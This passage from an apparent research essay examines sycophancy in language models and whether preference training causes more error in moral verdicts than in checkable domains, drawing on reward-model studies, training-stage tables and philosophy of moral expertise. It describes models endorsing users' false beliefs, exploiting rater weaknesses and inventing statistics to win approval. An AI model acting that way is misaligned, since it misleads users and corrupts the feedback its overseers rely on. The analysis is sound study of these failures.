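Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters might do this. Raters may find agreement kinder or more supportive even when they don't share the user's belief, which would fit Sharma and colleagues' finding that matching the user's views predicts people's choices. Or they may hold the same false belief and approve a wrong answer because it matches what they already think, which is agreement error. If agreement error is common, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also rates the answers, as when a user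 gives a thumbs-up to advice about her own quarrel. Shapira and colleagues offer this as a conjecture and don't test it.

### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested how often the reward difference is positive, using factual questions from existing tests, including one built around common misconceptions. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's position and 64 that corrected it, then scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human choices.

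Corrections had the higher average score on most factual prompts, but agreeing answers scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%, where these reward models would have trained a model to endorse the mistake. That share was slightly larger when the user challenged the model. It was similar for all three reward models, even though the largest had well over ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

They then checked whether the reward difference predicts behaviour. They generated several answers to each prompt with a separate Llama 3 model and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the selected answer agree with the user more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. The same model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

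The 30% to 40% figure is less certain than the predicted direction. Shapira and colleagues obtained the two sets of answers by instructing the model either to support the user or to put accuracy first, and these instructions may also have changed the tone. If so, a reward model that scores warm or confident writing higher would appear to reward agreement. Some of the prompts are also odd. In one, a user suggests that the answer to "What is your favorite color?" is blue, which is not a misconception. The formula assumes unlimited data and a perfect optimiser, so real training runs will follow it only approximately.

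### Firm views and open questions

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) matters a great deal for morality. It is largest when *p* is 0.5 and close to zero when the model almost always corrects the user or almost always agrees. To see the effect, suppose all agreeing answers earn the same reward and all correcting answers earn the same lower reward. The chance of agreeing after training is then

*p* × exp(*β*Δ) / (*p* × exp(*β*Δ) + 1 − *p*)

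Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(*β*Δ), whatever they were before. If raters choose agreement 73% of the time and the pressure is 1, *β*Δ equals 1 and the odds grow by a factor of 2.72. A model that agreed with the false belief 2% of the time had odds of 1 to 49, which become about 1 to 18, or 5.3% of the time. A model that agreed half the time had even odds, and now agrees 73% of the time. The same rater bias adds 3 percentage points in the first case and 23 in the second.

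| Chance of agreeing before training | After, *β*Δ = 1 | After, *β*Δ = 2 | After, *β*Δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 13% | 53% |
| 20% | 40% | 65% | 93% |
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 98% |

A firm view gives only limited protection. With a stronger bias or more pressure, even the model that started at 2% endorses the false belief about half the time.

Models lean clearly one way on many moral questions. If a user claims that it was fine to poison a neighbour's dog for barking, a chatbot will hardly ever agree, with or without preference training. Models may also be less undecided on harder cases than one would expect. When De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues reversed the order of the options in ambiguous dilemmas, the small Google model they tested changed its verdict far less often than if it had chosen at random, even before training. This consistency is only indirect evidence, though, because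 a model can give the same verdict when the options are reordered and still change it to agree with a user who takes a side.

Thoughtful people could answer the sister's question about her brother's share of the funeral bill either way, and a model might too. Users presumably bring chatbots more questions like hers than questions about poisoned dogs, because they don't need advice on the easy ones. If so, rater bias has the most influence on answers to the moral questions people actually ask, and those answers are also the hardest to show to be wrong.

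A model's average agreement with users over many questions doesn't show how consistently it answers each one. Suppose a model sides with users half the time on moral questions. If it has an even chance of siding with the user on each question, a *β*Δ of 1 raises its agreement by 23 points. If it sides with the user 98% of the time on half the questions and 2% of the time on the rest, the same bias raises its agreement by only about 2 points. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to put each question to the model many times before preference training.

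### How much sycophancy comes before preference training

Preference training can only reweight answers that the model already gives, so much of its effect depends on what the model learned beforehand. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tracked sycophancy throughout training. It used three small open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, because their developers had published copies from each stage and the training recipes.

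A model first learns to predict text (pre-training), then to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). Preference training comes next. OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 then went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which is meant to reward answers that pass a check. SmolLM3's developers instead merged the preference-trained model with another version.

Yang and colleagues used three benchmarks. The factual benchmark measures how often a model abandons a correct answer in mathematics or medicine when the user pushes back. The opinion benchmark measures how often a model sides with the user's stated view on philosophy, politics or language research, with 50% as the neutral point. The social benchmark, ELEPHANT, measures how much a model's advice protects the user's self-image. In the table, scores are percentages and changes are in percentage points.

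| Benchmark | Model | After pre-training | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Change from preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | −5.4 | 42.6 |
| Factual | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | +3.3 | 67.9 |
| Factual | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | −5.8 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 0.0 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | +2.2 | 93.5 |
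| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | +7.2 | 93.5 |
| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | −2.4 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | +4.0 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | −0.8 | 74.0 |

Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training began. In every row, the score after fine-tuning was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

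On factual questions, preference training reduced sycophancy in two of the three families and increased it in OLMo 3. That increase came entirely from mathematics, where the rate rose from 46.9% to 53.5%. On medical questions, all three models kept correct answers more often after preference training. This is compatible with Shapira and colleagues' finding that reward models favour the correction on most factual prompts. On opinions, preference training never reduced sycophancy. Tülu 3 had the largest increase, mainly because the rate at which it sided with users on philosophy rose from 77.2% to 90.4%.

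The social score hides changes in opposite directions. In replies to posters whom readers of a Reddit forum had judged to be in the wrong, preference training made OLMo 3 more likely to comfort the poster (74.0% to 87.6%) and more likely to avoid direct advice (65.8% to 83.9%), but less likely to accept the poster's account (87.7% to 70.5%).

A small change near the top of a scale can reflect a fairly strong bias. Tülu 3's agreement on opinions rose from 84.8% after fine-tuning to 92.0% after preference training, which corresponds to a *β*Δ of about 0.7 if we treat all the questions as alike. The same *β*Δ would take a model from 50% to 67%. Yang and colleagues' headline figure, that 92% of the final agreement was already present after fine-tuning, also understates the effect of preference training on this benchmark, because it counts from zero although 50% is neutral. Counting from 50%,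 83% of the final excess agreement was present after fine-tuning, which still supports their main claim, though less strongly.

### Moral verdicts at each stage

Yang and colleagues also asked the models for a bare verdict on 2,000 of these forum posts, but left the results out of the social score. SmolLM3 cleared the poster 81.7% of the time after fine-tuning and 54.2% after preference training. The rate rose slightly for the other two models, from 88.4% to 90.6% for OLMo 3 and from 95.2% to 99.1% for Tülu 3.

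Part of SmolLM3's fall came from posts on which it gave no usable verdict, which Yang and colleagues counted as not sycophantic. Without those posts, its rate still fell from about 92% to 66%. Tülu 3's figures are also hard to interpret, because after preference training it cleared both parties in 99.4% of the pairs of posts that told the same dispute from opposite sides. A model that almost always answers "not at fault" may simply have a habit of giving that answer. Yang and colleagues make this point about the models before fine-tuning, and it seems to apply to the later versions of Tülu 3 too. The forum's verdicts are themselves moral judgments, so none of these percentages is an error rate.

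These results give a rough idea of how often the models sided with posters before preference training. All three already did so most of the time, so preference training had more room to lower that rate than to raise it. But this doesn't explain why the preference data lowered SmolLM3's rate and raised the other two models' rates.

### Whose preferences the models learned

Yang and colleagues conclude that developers' choices of training data may contribute more to sycophancy than people's preferences do. They looked for a pattern in each model's internal activity that distinguishes siding with a user from opposing them, and measured how strongly the training data activated it. Fine-tuning examples and preference examples activated it to a similar degree on average in two of the three model families, and the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples.

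This part of the evidence is weak. OLMo 3's highest-scoring dataset consisted of mathematics word problems, including one about a farmer called Mr Johnson weighing his cows, so the pattern may partly reflect stories about named people rather than sycophancy. Averages are also a poor guide to what preference training teaches, because the reward depends on how preferred answers differ from rejected ones. In Yang and colleagues' data, however, the preferred answers did activate the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones in all three families.

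People supplied few, if any, of the preferences, which is a larger problem for any conclusion about human approval. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that GPT-4o judged the answers. Tülu 3's developers had tried several models as judges and found that the best ones led to similar results, so they chose GPT-4o partly for its price and convenience. SmolLM3's developers reused Tülu 3's preference data. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the model's preference data combined pairs judged by a GPT model with pairs made by delta learning, a rule of thumb that takes the preferred answer from a stronger model and the rejected one from a weaker model.

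Data like these can still encourage sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that sycophantic agreement can spread through preference training even when the data are neutral. Machine-made preferences can also have other familiar biases, such as favoring longer answers. Before filtering, the preferred answer in about a fifth of OLMo 3's GPT-judged pairs was at least 538 tokens (roughly 400 words) longer than the rejected one.

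Human approval may also have entered earlier, during fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that much of the fine-tuning data came from leading commercial models, which had already gone through preference training. A small model that imitates their answers could learn sycophancy that human raters originally rewarded. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace this because the companies don't publish how they train their models. As a first check, they scored a public collection of human preferences for the same internal pattern. It scored lower than both the fine-tuning data and the preference data, but this again compares only averages.

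The study has other limits. It covered only three model families, all with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and tested them only in English. Other models did the scoring. The pre-trained models often produced incoherent text, which makes their scores hard to compare with later ones.

The two papers are compatible. Shapira and colleagues explain what preference training does to a tendency a model already has, and Yang and colleagues show that the tendency can be strong before preference training. Together, the papers weaken the second premise of the argument for a moral gap, that developers train models' moral verdicts with the same kind of approval. If a model sides with users mainly because it imitated texts that did so, its error on moral questions may have little to do with how raters judge moral answers.

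### What to re-estimate for morality

Four quantities would have to be estimated again for moral questions.

1. Rater bias is the average log-odds with which raters choose an answer that endorses a user's mistaken belief over one that corrects it. The reward models on factual questions suggest that it is positive for some questions and negative for others, so a single figure would hide a lot. In morality, raters may disagree about which answer is the correction, but their preference for agreement as such is still measurable, because researchers can put the same dispute to them from each side. There are reasons to expect this bias to be strong where raters have firm moral convictions.

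2. The model's prior uncertainty is its chance of siding with the user on each question before preference training. This should vary more between moral questions than the contrast between "moral" and "factual" suggests. A model may be as sure about the poisoned dog as it is about a simple sum, and as unsure about the funeral bill as it is about a difficult diagnosis.

3. Training pressure is the easiest of the four to carry over, since a developer usually trains one model on all subjects together. In the formula it appears only as a multiplier of reward, so doubling the pressure has the same effect as doubling every reward difference. It may still vary in practice if moral questions make up a small part of the training data, or if a few moral answers earn unusually high rewards.

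4. Later correction is whatever subsequent training does to the result. It can make things worse. OLMo 3's largest increase on the opinion benchmark after pre-training, 11.7 points, came in the final round of reinforcement learning. Shapira and colleagues propose a deliberate correction, which subtracts a penalty from the reward of every answer that endorses a false belief. With constant rewards, the right penalty is exactly Δ, and they prove that their method changes the trained model as little as possible while preventing agreement from rising. They haven't tested it in training. To apply it, a developer must know which of the users' beliefs are false, and for moral beliefs there is no agreed list.

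## Allowing for the lack of outside correction in morality

Lists of false beliefs exist for arithmetic and medicine because events regularly show people that they are wrong about such things, as when a program crashes or a patient who should have recovered gets worse. This is outside correction, in which something exposes a mistaken judgment without itself resting on judgments of the same kind. If the sister pays the funeral bills using the model's faulty total, her payment will fall 100 euros short and someone will ask for the rest. No shortfall will reveal the mistake if the model was wrong to tell her that her brother had wronged the others. Moral verdicts seem to lack outside correction, which is one of the two main reasons to expect more error in them than in answers in checkable domains.

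### Where correction acts

In checkable domains, outside correction improves raters' skill, removes errors from the training data and catches a model's mistakes once people are using it.

A rater who checks sums has had teachers mark thousands of her own, and a programmer has seen his own code fail many times. This experience teaches them what wrong answers tend to look like and how far to trust a first impression. People also get plenty of feedback on their moral judgments, starting with the parents who tell a child off for taking his sister's toy. But that feedback consists of more moral judgments, so if a whole community shares a mistake, its members will correct one another towards it.

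On checkable questions, developers can also correct the training data by running a program before rewarding it, or by comparing an answer with a key and discarding it if it is wrong. Wen and colleagues, for instance, limited the growth of false approval by using an accurate reward. Nobody can repeat that experiment with moral verdicts, because it requires knowing which verdicts are right. Developers can discard moral examples that get the facts wrong and ask more careful people to judge the rest again, but the new judgments only bring the data closer to what careful people approve.

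Once a model is in use, a program that fooled its rater may still crash for a customer. The customer complains, and the developer can fix the next version even if nobody had suspected a fault. Moral advice also has consequences, and the brother might stop speaking to his family after his sister confronts him. But a fair accusation can split a family as easily as an unfair one, so nobody can tell from the quarrel whether the model was right.

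Moral verdicts depend partly on facts people can check, so morality gets some outside correction, but nothing comparable corrects the moral part of the judgment. Checkable domains get less correction than they could, because people don't always accept it. Irikefe's *The Calibration Challenge to Philosophical Intuitions* describes a survey in which Schaffner and Luks asked almost 700 American adults which of two inauguration photographs showed the larger crowd. Donald Trump's was clearly half empty and Barack Obama's was full. About 15% of Trump voters picked Trump's, compared with 3% of people who hadn't voted.

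### Ryberg and Rini on moral expertise

Philosophers have disagreed about whether anyone can become a moral expert without an independent standard to learn from. The dispute grew out of experiments suggesting that distorting influences affect ordinary people's moral intuitions (moral beliefs reached without conscious reasoning). Some philosophers replied that philosophical training makes their own intuitions more reliable, just as a mathematician has better intuitions about infinite series than a layperson. Ryberg criticized this comparison in a 2013 paper, and Rini defends a version of it in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*.

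Ryberg first compares how beginners react to hard cases in chess and in morality. A beginner at chess has at most a vague impression of a difficult position, so an expert's quick judgment must come from experience. But laypeople have strong and immediate views about difficult moral cases, so if philosophers have them too, special experience probably isn't the source. Rini answers that laypeople also have ready opinions about how objects will move, what is wrong with a patient and whether a defendant is guilty. Physicists, doctors and judges are still experts, so the beginner's reaction is a poor test of whether expertise is possible.

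Ryberg's other argument is that experience makes people better at something only if there is a standard for doing it well or badly. Mathematicians have the validity of proofs, and chess players have wins and losses. Ryberg calls such a standard an "intuition-independent criterion" and holds that moral theory usually has none. A philosopher who rejects a theory because it has a counter-intuitive implication is relying on her intuition, and she doesn't find out later whether she was right.

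Rini points out that philosophers rarely accept a single intuition on its own authority. In reflective equilibrium, a method that John Rawls made famous, they adjust intuitions and general principles until they all fit together, so each intuition is tested against something other than itself. Ryberg could demand a test that uses no moral intuitions at all, but Rini argues that requiring a fully independent standard would also disqualify experts in other fields. People can assess a particular perception only by whether it fits with other perceptions, yet piano tuners and air traffic controllers clearly perceive some things better than the rest of us. Physicists and doctors justify observations and principles by how well they fit with others, and lawyers assess a ruling against legal principles and precedents.

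One could object that physicists and doctors get outside correction, since predictions can fail and patients may not recover. Rini replies in a footnote that the observations used to check a theory may themselves depend on the theory, so the check may not be fully independent, but she leaves the matter open. She concludes that the comparison with mathematics may fail while comparisons with physics, medicine and law survive. She infers from this that critics of moral expertise would do better to look for direct evidence that philosophers' intuitions are biased, and that morality may be more like a subject people learn from experience, as Aristotle and Dewey thought, than one they work out by pure reasoning.

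Rini makes a good case that expertise doesn't require a perfectly independent standard. But false approval depends on how often mistakes come to light, and a partly independent check can expose many of them. A wrong theory may influence how a doctor reads a scan, but it won't stop her patient from dying. Of Rini's examples, law is the most like morality, since courts correct legal judgments with more legal judgments. But a final court's ruling also helps settle what the law is. Whether anyone's approval similarly helps settle what is moral is a separate question.

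Even if moral philosophers are experts, most raters aren't moral philosophers. There is also little sign that philosophers have the kind of advantage chess masters have. Andow (2015), in *Expecting moral philosophers to be reliable*, argues against Ryberg that philosophers get enough feedback on the quality of their intuitions. But in an experiment described in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, the framing of a case affected the judgments of both moral philosophers and laypeople. The effect was somewhat smaller for the philosophers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The experiment measures only part of expertise, because someone can be consistent across framings and still be wrong.

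### Choosing whom to trust

The lack of an outside standard also makes it hard to pick good raters. A developer can test how well people judge code and hire those who pass. For moral verdicts, the developer can test people's knowledge of the facts or of ethical theory, but can assess their moral judgment only by relying on someone else's.

A related difficulty underlies a puzzle that *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (McGrath, 2011) poses for philosophers who believe in moral facts. People readily take a doctor's word about a drug, but they find it odder for someone to believe that eating meat is wrong merely because a moral expert said so. Yet if there are moral facts to discover, some people should be better at discovering them, and it should make sense for others to defer to those people.

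*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* traces the suspicion of moral deference to the oddness of deferring to a peer, someone no better placed to know than oneself. The lack of an independent check helps explain why people would see one another as peers on moral questions. A patient with no medical training can find out how many of a surgeon's patients survived, but nobody can compile a moral adviser's record without first deciding which advice was right. In *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, Sherman (2014) takes McGrath's arguments to imply that he can't regard his own moral judgment as more credible than other people's, and he challenges that conclusion. If McGrath is right, a developer has no neutral grounds for preferring one group of moral raters to another.

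### Calibrating moral judgment

Intuition can also be thought of as an instrument. Cummins (1998), in *Reflections on reflective equilibrium*, observes that reflective equilibrium has the same form as ordinary scientific method, in which researchers adjust theory and data to each other. But scientists can calibrate the instruments that supply their data. When Galileo reported mountains on the moon, his critics could ask whether the telescope had produced them. According to Cummins, the proper reply was to point the telescope at objects of known size, shape and distance and see what distortions it introduced.

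As Irikefe explains, Cummins thinks that philosophers can't calibrate intuitions against an answer key. The answers couldn't come from intuitions, including those of experts, or from any other source that itself needed calibrating. A key containing only cases on which everyone already agreed would be pointless. A complete theory of the subject, established on other grounds, might work. But anyone who had such a theory could use it to answer every question directly, so they would no longer need intuitions by the time they could test them.

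Irikefe thinks these demands are too strict, because eyesight would not meet them either. An eye test relies on the vision of the specialist who runs it, and if someone has tested the specialist, that test relied on the tester's vision. People also learned the sizes of the objects in front of Galileo's telescope by looking at them. Yet eye tests work well enough for people to get the right glasses.

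Weinberg, Crowley and colleagues (2012), in *Intuition & Calibration*, propose a weaker requirement. We can calibrate an instrument by checking it on part of its subject matter if we also have a theory of how it works that gives us reason to trust it on the rest. Galileo's telescope needed both the check and the theory. Irikefe quotes Machery's observation that people had checked it against objects on earth, such as towers, but not against lunar mountains. At least one of Galileo's opponents exploited the possibility that it behaved differently when pointed at the sky.

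Weinberg and colleagues conclude that philosophers do not yet have a good way to calibrate their intuitions, though they may find one. Irikefe is more hopeful. He would start from easy, everyday judgments, such as that a particular act is cruel. He would then extend our trust in them to less familiar cases, because he thinks people use the same abilities in both. He restricts this to cases that could easily happen in the actual world, and would use experiments to determine whether a given case produces reliable judgments.

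For raters, this would mean trusting them on the funeral bill because they did well on the poisoned dog. Although the two questions may well draw on the same abilities, the funeral question is hard because its considerations conflict. The brother's income is a reason to ask him to pay more, while his payments for the nursing home are a reason not to. The dog question involves little conflict of this kind, so it is a poor test of how well raters weigh competing considerations. Also, people know the right answer about the dog through moral judgment, even though nobody doubts it, so the method can extend trust from easy moral judgments to harder ones but doesn't provide outside correction.

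### Persistence and size

If the moral part of a verdict gets no outside correction, mistakes will last longer and be harder to see, but people won't necessarily make more of them to begin with. A student whose homework nobody marks does no worse on the first exercise than a student whose teacher marks everything. The first student falls behind later, by repeating mistakes the other has learned to avoid.

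A simple model shows how persistence can turn into size. Let *e* be the share of a person's judgments that are mistaken. Each year she acquires mistakes in a fraction *n* of the matters she had right, and correction removes a fraction *c* of the mistakes she already had. Her share of mistakes settles where gains and losses balance:

*e* = *n* / (*n* + *c*)

If *n* is 2% and *c* is 18%, she ends up mistaken 10% of the time. If correction then weakens until *c* is 3%, while *n* stays the same, her share of mistakes rises to only 11.5% after one year, but it reaches 22% after ten years and eventually approaches 40%. If she acquired no new mistakes, weaker correction would only make the old ones last longer.

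A lack of outside correction increases error only if something keeps producing error. Preference training could do so, because each new model can learn from text that earlier models wrote. If raters approve a mistaken pattern of moral verdicts and nothing exposes it, the next generation of models may start with the mistake. But mistakes accumulate only if they are similar enough, because raters' errors in different directions may partly cancel out in the training data.

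A better argument for a larger gap is that outside correction hasn't trained people's moral judgment the way it trained their reading and programming. The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiments had years of such correction and still approved many wrong answers, even before the model's preference training. If the correction lowered their false approval rate, we should expect a higher rate for moral verdicts of similar difficulty, even before the model has learned to exploit raters' weaknesses.

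Unlike the argument from persistence, this argument supports a larger error from the start. It depends on correction having made those readers and programmers better judges. That is very plausible, but Wen and colleagues didn't compare them with less practised raters, so their results don't show how large the effect is. The experts in *QEDBench* don't settle the matter either, because they had more time than hurried raters as well as more training.

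The qualifier "of similar difficulty" also matters, because the wrong answers in the reading task were the most tempting ones available, while many moral questions are easy. People have also had far more practice at judging one another's conduct than at judging Python programs, and some of that practice may help even though its feedback came from other people. Finally, we can't infer from a higher starting rate how many points preference training would add. That depends on whether models can find weaknesses in raters' moral judgment as readily as they found them in the programmers' tests.

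### Checking the facts behind a verdict

Developers and users can partly make up for the missing correction, most easily by checking facts. Suppose the model blamed the brother partly because it assumed he had contributed nothing to their mother's care. Bank statements showing that he had paid for the nursing home would prove that assumption wrong, whatever anyone thinks about fairness. Checking facts also works against many attempts to persuade. Wen and colleagues' trained model won approval by inventing statistics. If a model defends a moral verdict with an invented study, someone can look for the study.

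Checking the facts behind a moral verdict is outside correction in the full sense, but it can't correct a verdict that is wrong even though all its factual premises are true. If 30 of 100 wrong verdicts rest on false factual claims, perfect fact-checking can fix at most those 30. It may also make the other 70 more convincing, since a rater who has confirmed every fact may feel that she has checked the verdict.

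### Consistency and its limits

Another substitute is to compare the model's verdicts on cases that are alike. If the model tells a sister that her brother wronged the family, and tells the brother, on the same facts, that he didn't, at least one answer is wrong, even if nobody knows which.

Suppose researchers present a model with 100 disputes, once from each side, and get contradictory verdicts in 30 of them. If each dispute has a definite answer and every verdict is either right or wrong, exactly 30 of the 60 contradictory verdicts are wrong. The 140 verdicts in the other disputes could be anywhere from all right to all wrong, so between 15% and 85% of the full 200 are mistaken. Tests like this can therefore establish a minimum error rate but not the total, because they miss mistakes that the model makes consistently from both sides.

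Consistency would be a more powerful check if moral truths supported one another the way truths about geography do. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, discusses a remark by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that true things form a connected web into which lies don't fit. If New York is east of San Francisco, San Francisco is west of New York, so knowing either fact lets us fill in or correct the other. A detective relies on such connections to expose a false story that several witnesses have agreed on, because it will eventually contradict something she has established. In principle, a model could use them to correct mistakes in its own training data.

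Queloz argues that values may not fit together like this. He draws on value pluralism, the view that there are many distinct values and that no common scale or fixed ranking settles every conflict between them. Honesty may be a reason to tell a friend a painful truth while kindness is a reason to keep quiet. Both claims can be true, whereas at least one of two conflicting beliefs about geography must be false. The person has to judge which claim matters more in the situation, and deleting one to make the set consistent would discard a truth. Queloz was criticizing a project that extracted moral requirements from a model's training data and then filtered them for consistency.

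If pluralism is right, consistency can't correct moral data as much as it corrects geographical data. But this objection is much weaker against the test that describes one dispute from both sides. "Honesty favours telling her" and "kindness favours silence" are compatible because each describes one consideration. "He wronged the family" and "he did not wrong the family" contradict each other because they are verdicts on the same act, which is the same whoever asks.

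Queloz comes closer to defending different answers when he discusses a person's own choices. He holds that even after hearing every relevant consideration, a person still has to decide what matters most to her. Two people in similar situations might then rightly choose differently, for instance between a career in philosophy and one in consulting. A model could reasonably help each of them reach a different decision, but that is no reason to blame the brother in one conversation and clear him in the next. Pluralism is also controversial. Utilitarians, for example, think apparent conflicts of value disappear once one works out which option produces the most utility.

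Even where consistency is the right aim, it can't correct a shared starting point that is mistaken. Someone who believes that only her own group matters can apply that belief to every case without contradicting herself. Bentham's Bulldog similarly worries that careful reflection might make very capable AIs' beliefs coherent without correcting mistaken starting points.

### Regret as a signal

A developer could also ask users months later whether they regret following a model's moral advice. This would catch some mistakes that immediate thumbs-up ratings miss. The sister might discover the nursing-home payments, or realise that she had been angry about something else when she asked.

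Regret is hard to interpret, though. According to Queloz, when one value rightly outweighs another, regret can remain as a recognition of what was lost. The sister may have been right to confront her brother and still regret the damage to their relationship. If a developer treated her regret as a correction, the model would learn to avoid giving advice that requires sacrifice.

The opposite problem is that bad advice may never cause regret in the person who asked for it. A user who is told that he owes his siblings nothing may stay happy with the answer, and nobody asks the siblings, who are the ones harmed, to rate the conversation. Regret is most informative when it comes from discovering a fact, because it is then a delayed check on the facts. Otherwise it is another moral judgment about the original choice, though perhaps a better considered one.

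### Borrowing a record from checkable questions

Developers might test methods of reasoning outside ethics, then apply the reliable ones to moral questions. Carl Shulman's plan would select methods by their record on checkable questions. As Bentham's Bulldog describes it, the competing AIs would differ in how much weight they give to intuitions, whether they favour intuitions about particular cases or general principles, and how they trade simplicity against fit with the data. The checkable questions might come from mathematics, physical science and forecasting.

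The plan has half of what Weinberg and colleagues require. A long record on checkable questions would be an excellent test on part of the subject matter, but the plan lacks a theory of why methods that succeed there should also succeed in ethics.

The record might not even distinguish between methods of moral reasoning. Two AIs could reason identically about proofs and forecasts, but on moral questions one could give priority to intuitions about particular cases and the other to general principles. Both could get 95% of the checkable questions right and still disagree about the brother. No amount of further testing on proofs and forecasts would show which AI to trust on moral questions.

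Choosing an AI by its record on verifiable questions could also favour a habit that causes trouble in ethics. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that success on these questions may come mostly from finding simple theories that fit the data. If value pluralists are right, there may be no simple theory of ethics to find, and an AI chosen for its skill at finding such theories might explain away real conflicts between values.

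Bentham's Bulldog responds to these worries by suggesting that training AIs to be accurate might improve their starting intuitions as well as their reasoning. For example, people often neglect the scale of a problem because they can't picture it, and a very capable AI might not have this weakness. Developers could also combine several of the most successful AIs and rely on the points where the AIs agree. The first suggestion is more persuasive for recognisable biases than for disputes in which nobody knows which side is biased. Agreement is strong evidence only if the AIs are unlikely to share the same mistakes, and AIs that learned about morality from the same human writing might well share them.

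In a second plan that Bentham's Bulldog discusses, human philosophers would grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning rather than on whether they reached the philosophers' conclusions. The best AIs would then grade the next generation, and so on. People can often recognise better philosophy than they can write, and the plan relies on this. But it again trains AIs on approval. If philosophers sometimes mistake clever bad arguments for good ones, the first generation will learn to produce such arguments and may reward them in the next.

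Another proposal would use checkable questions to directly discourage models from winning approval for wrong answers. Developers would train a model on human feedback as usual, except that raters' approval of a provably wrong answer would lower its score, so a convincing wrong answer would score worse than an unconvincing one. They would hope that this made the model worse at defending wrong answers in general, including ones nobody can prove wrong.

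Whether that hope is realistic depends on whether the model learns to distinguish moral questions from checkable ones. A persuasive trick, such as an invented statistic, might earn one point on moral questions because raters fall for it, and lose one point on checkable questions because of the penalty. If 80% of the training questions are checkable and the model treats all questions alike, the trick loses 0.6 points on average, so training discourages it on both kinds of question. If the model can distinguish the two kinds, it scores highest by using the trick only on moral questions. Models can usually distinguish a question about a sum from one about a family quarrel. Developers would therefore have to show that what the model learned on checkable questions carried over to moral ones, which would require some way to recognise wrong moral answers.

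The proposal also works better for some errors than others. Invented evidence works much the same way in any subject, so a model might learn to avoid it altogether. Endorsing a user's moral belief is different because the penalty for it, like the one Shapira and colleagues propose, works only on beliefs that developers know to be false.

Anyone who infers reliability in ethics in these ways also has to consider whether failures in reading and programming imply failures in ethics. Anyone who accepts only one of these inferences has to explain why reliability and unreliability carry over differently.

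The answer probably differs from one ability or weakness to another. Knowing how to test a program is of little use in judging the brother, as is a model's knack for passing simple tests. The ability to spot a contradiction helps in both settings, and a weakness for confident writing does harm in both. Reliability is at a disadvantage in the move to ethics because outside correction helped to produce it in checkable domains and maintains it there, whereas a rater's weakness for confident writing needs no such support.

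Researchers could test how well these abilities and weaknesses carry over between subjects that have answer keys. For instance, they could measure how often people with long training in programming approve wrong answers in medicine or law. If heavy correction in one subject made people better judges in another, that would support the idea that reliability carries over. Otherwise, there would be less reason to expect raters' skill in checkable subjects to keep them from approving wrong moral verdicts.

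## Allowing for the strong convictions raters already hold

The raters who judged code and reading passages mostly had no stake in the answer and no prior opinion about it. Similarly, a rater who sees the model's total for the three funeral bills has no prior opinion about whether it should be 4,515, so she has to check the working or add up the figures herself. But if she firmly believes that people who earn more should pay more, she can approve the verdict on the brother as soon as she reads it, whatever argument comes with it. This is the other main reason to expect more error in moral verdicts. However, a firm belief also makes a rater harder to fool, so it can lower the false approval rate as well as raise it.

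### How far an argument can move a rater

Suppose a model's argument favours its verdict by a likelihood ratio of 5, meaning that a rater would be five times as likely to see an argument this good if the verdict were right as if it were wrong. By Bayes' rule, she should multiply her odds that the verdict is right by 5. An equally good argument against the verdict should make her divide them by 5.

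| Confidence in the verdict beforehand | After an argument for it | After an argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 1% |
| 50% | 83% | 17% |
| 95% | 99% | 79% |

If raters approve any verdict they think is more likely right than wrong, the argument determines only the undecided rater's approval. The rater who starts at 5% still rejects the verdict after hearing a good argument for it, and the one who starts at 95% still approves it after hearing a good argument against it.

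Strong convictions protect raters against persuasion error but expose them to agreement error, because convinced raters also approve wrong answers that match their beliefs. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong moral verdicts, and training raises the number backed by convincing arguments from 30 to 60. Undecided raters approve 30 of the wrong verdicts before training and 60 after. Convinced raters who mistakenly believe 20 of the verdicts approve those 20 both times. If they mistakenly believe 70, they approve 70 both times, which is more than undecided raters approve even after training.

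A strong conviction therefore helps only to the extent that it is correct. A convinced rater resists good arguments as firmly as bad ones, because she can't use her certainty to tell them apart. To raise a rater's credence in a claim from 5% to above 50%, a model would need an argument with a likelihood ratio above 19, or two independent arguments with a ratio of 5 each.

So far the model's verdicts have stayed fixed while its arguments improved. Training can also change the verdicts, which is the easier way to win approval from convinced raters. Suppose raters are convinced of the right answer to 80 of 100 yes-or-no moral questions and of the wrong answer to the other 20. A model that answers at random gets 50 wrong, and raters approve the 10 of those that match their mistaken beliefs, so the false approval rate is 20%. If training teaches the model to say whatever raters believe, its correctness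 rises from 50% to 80%, but the false approval rate rises to 100% because raters approve all 20 of its wrong verdicts.

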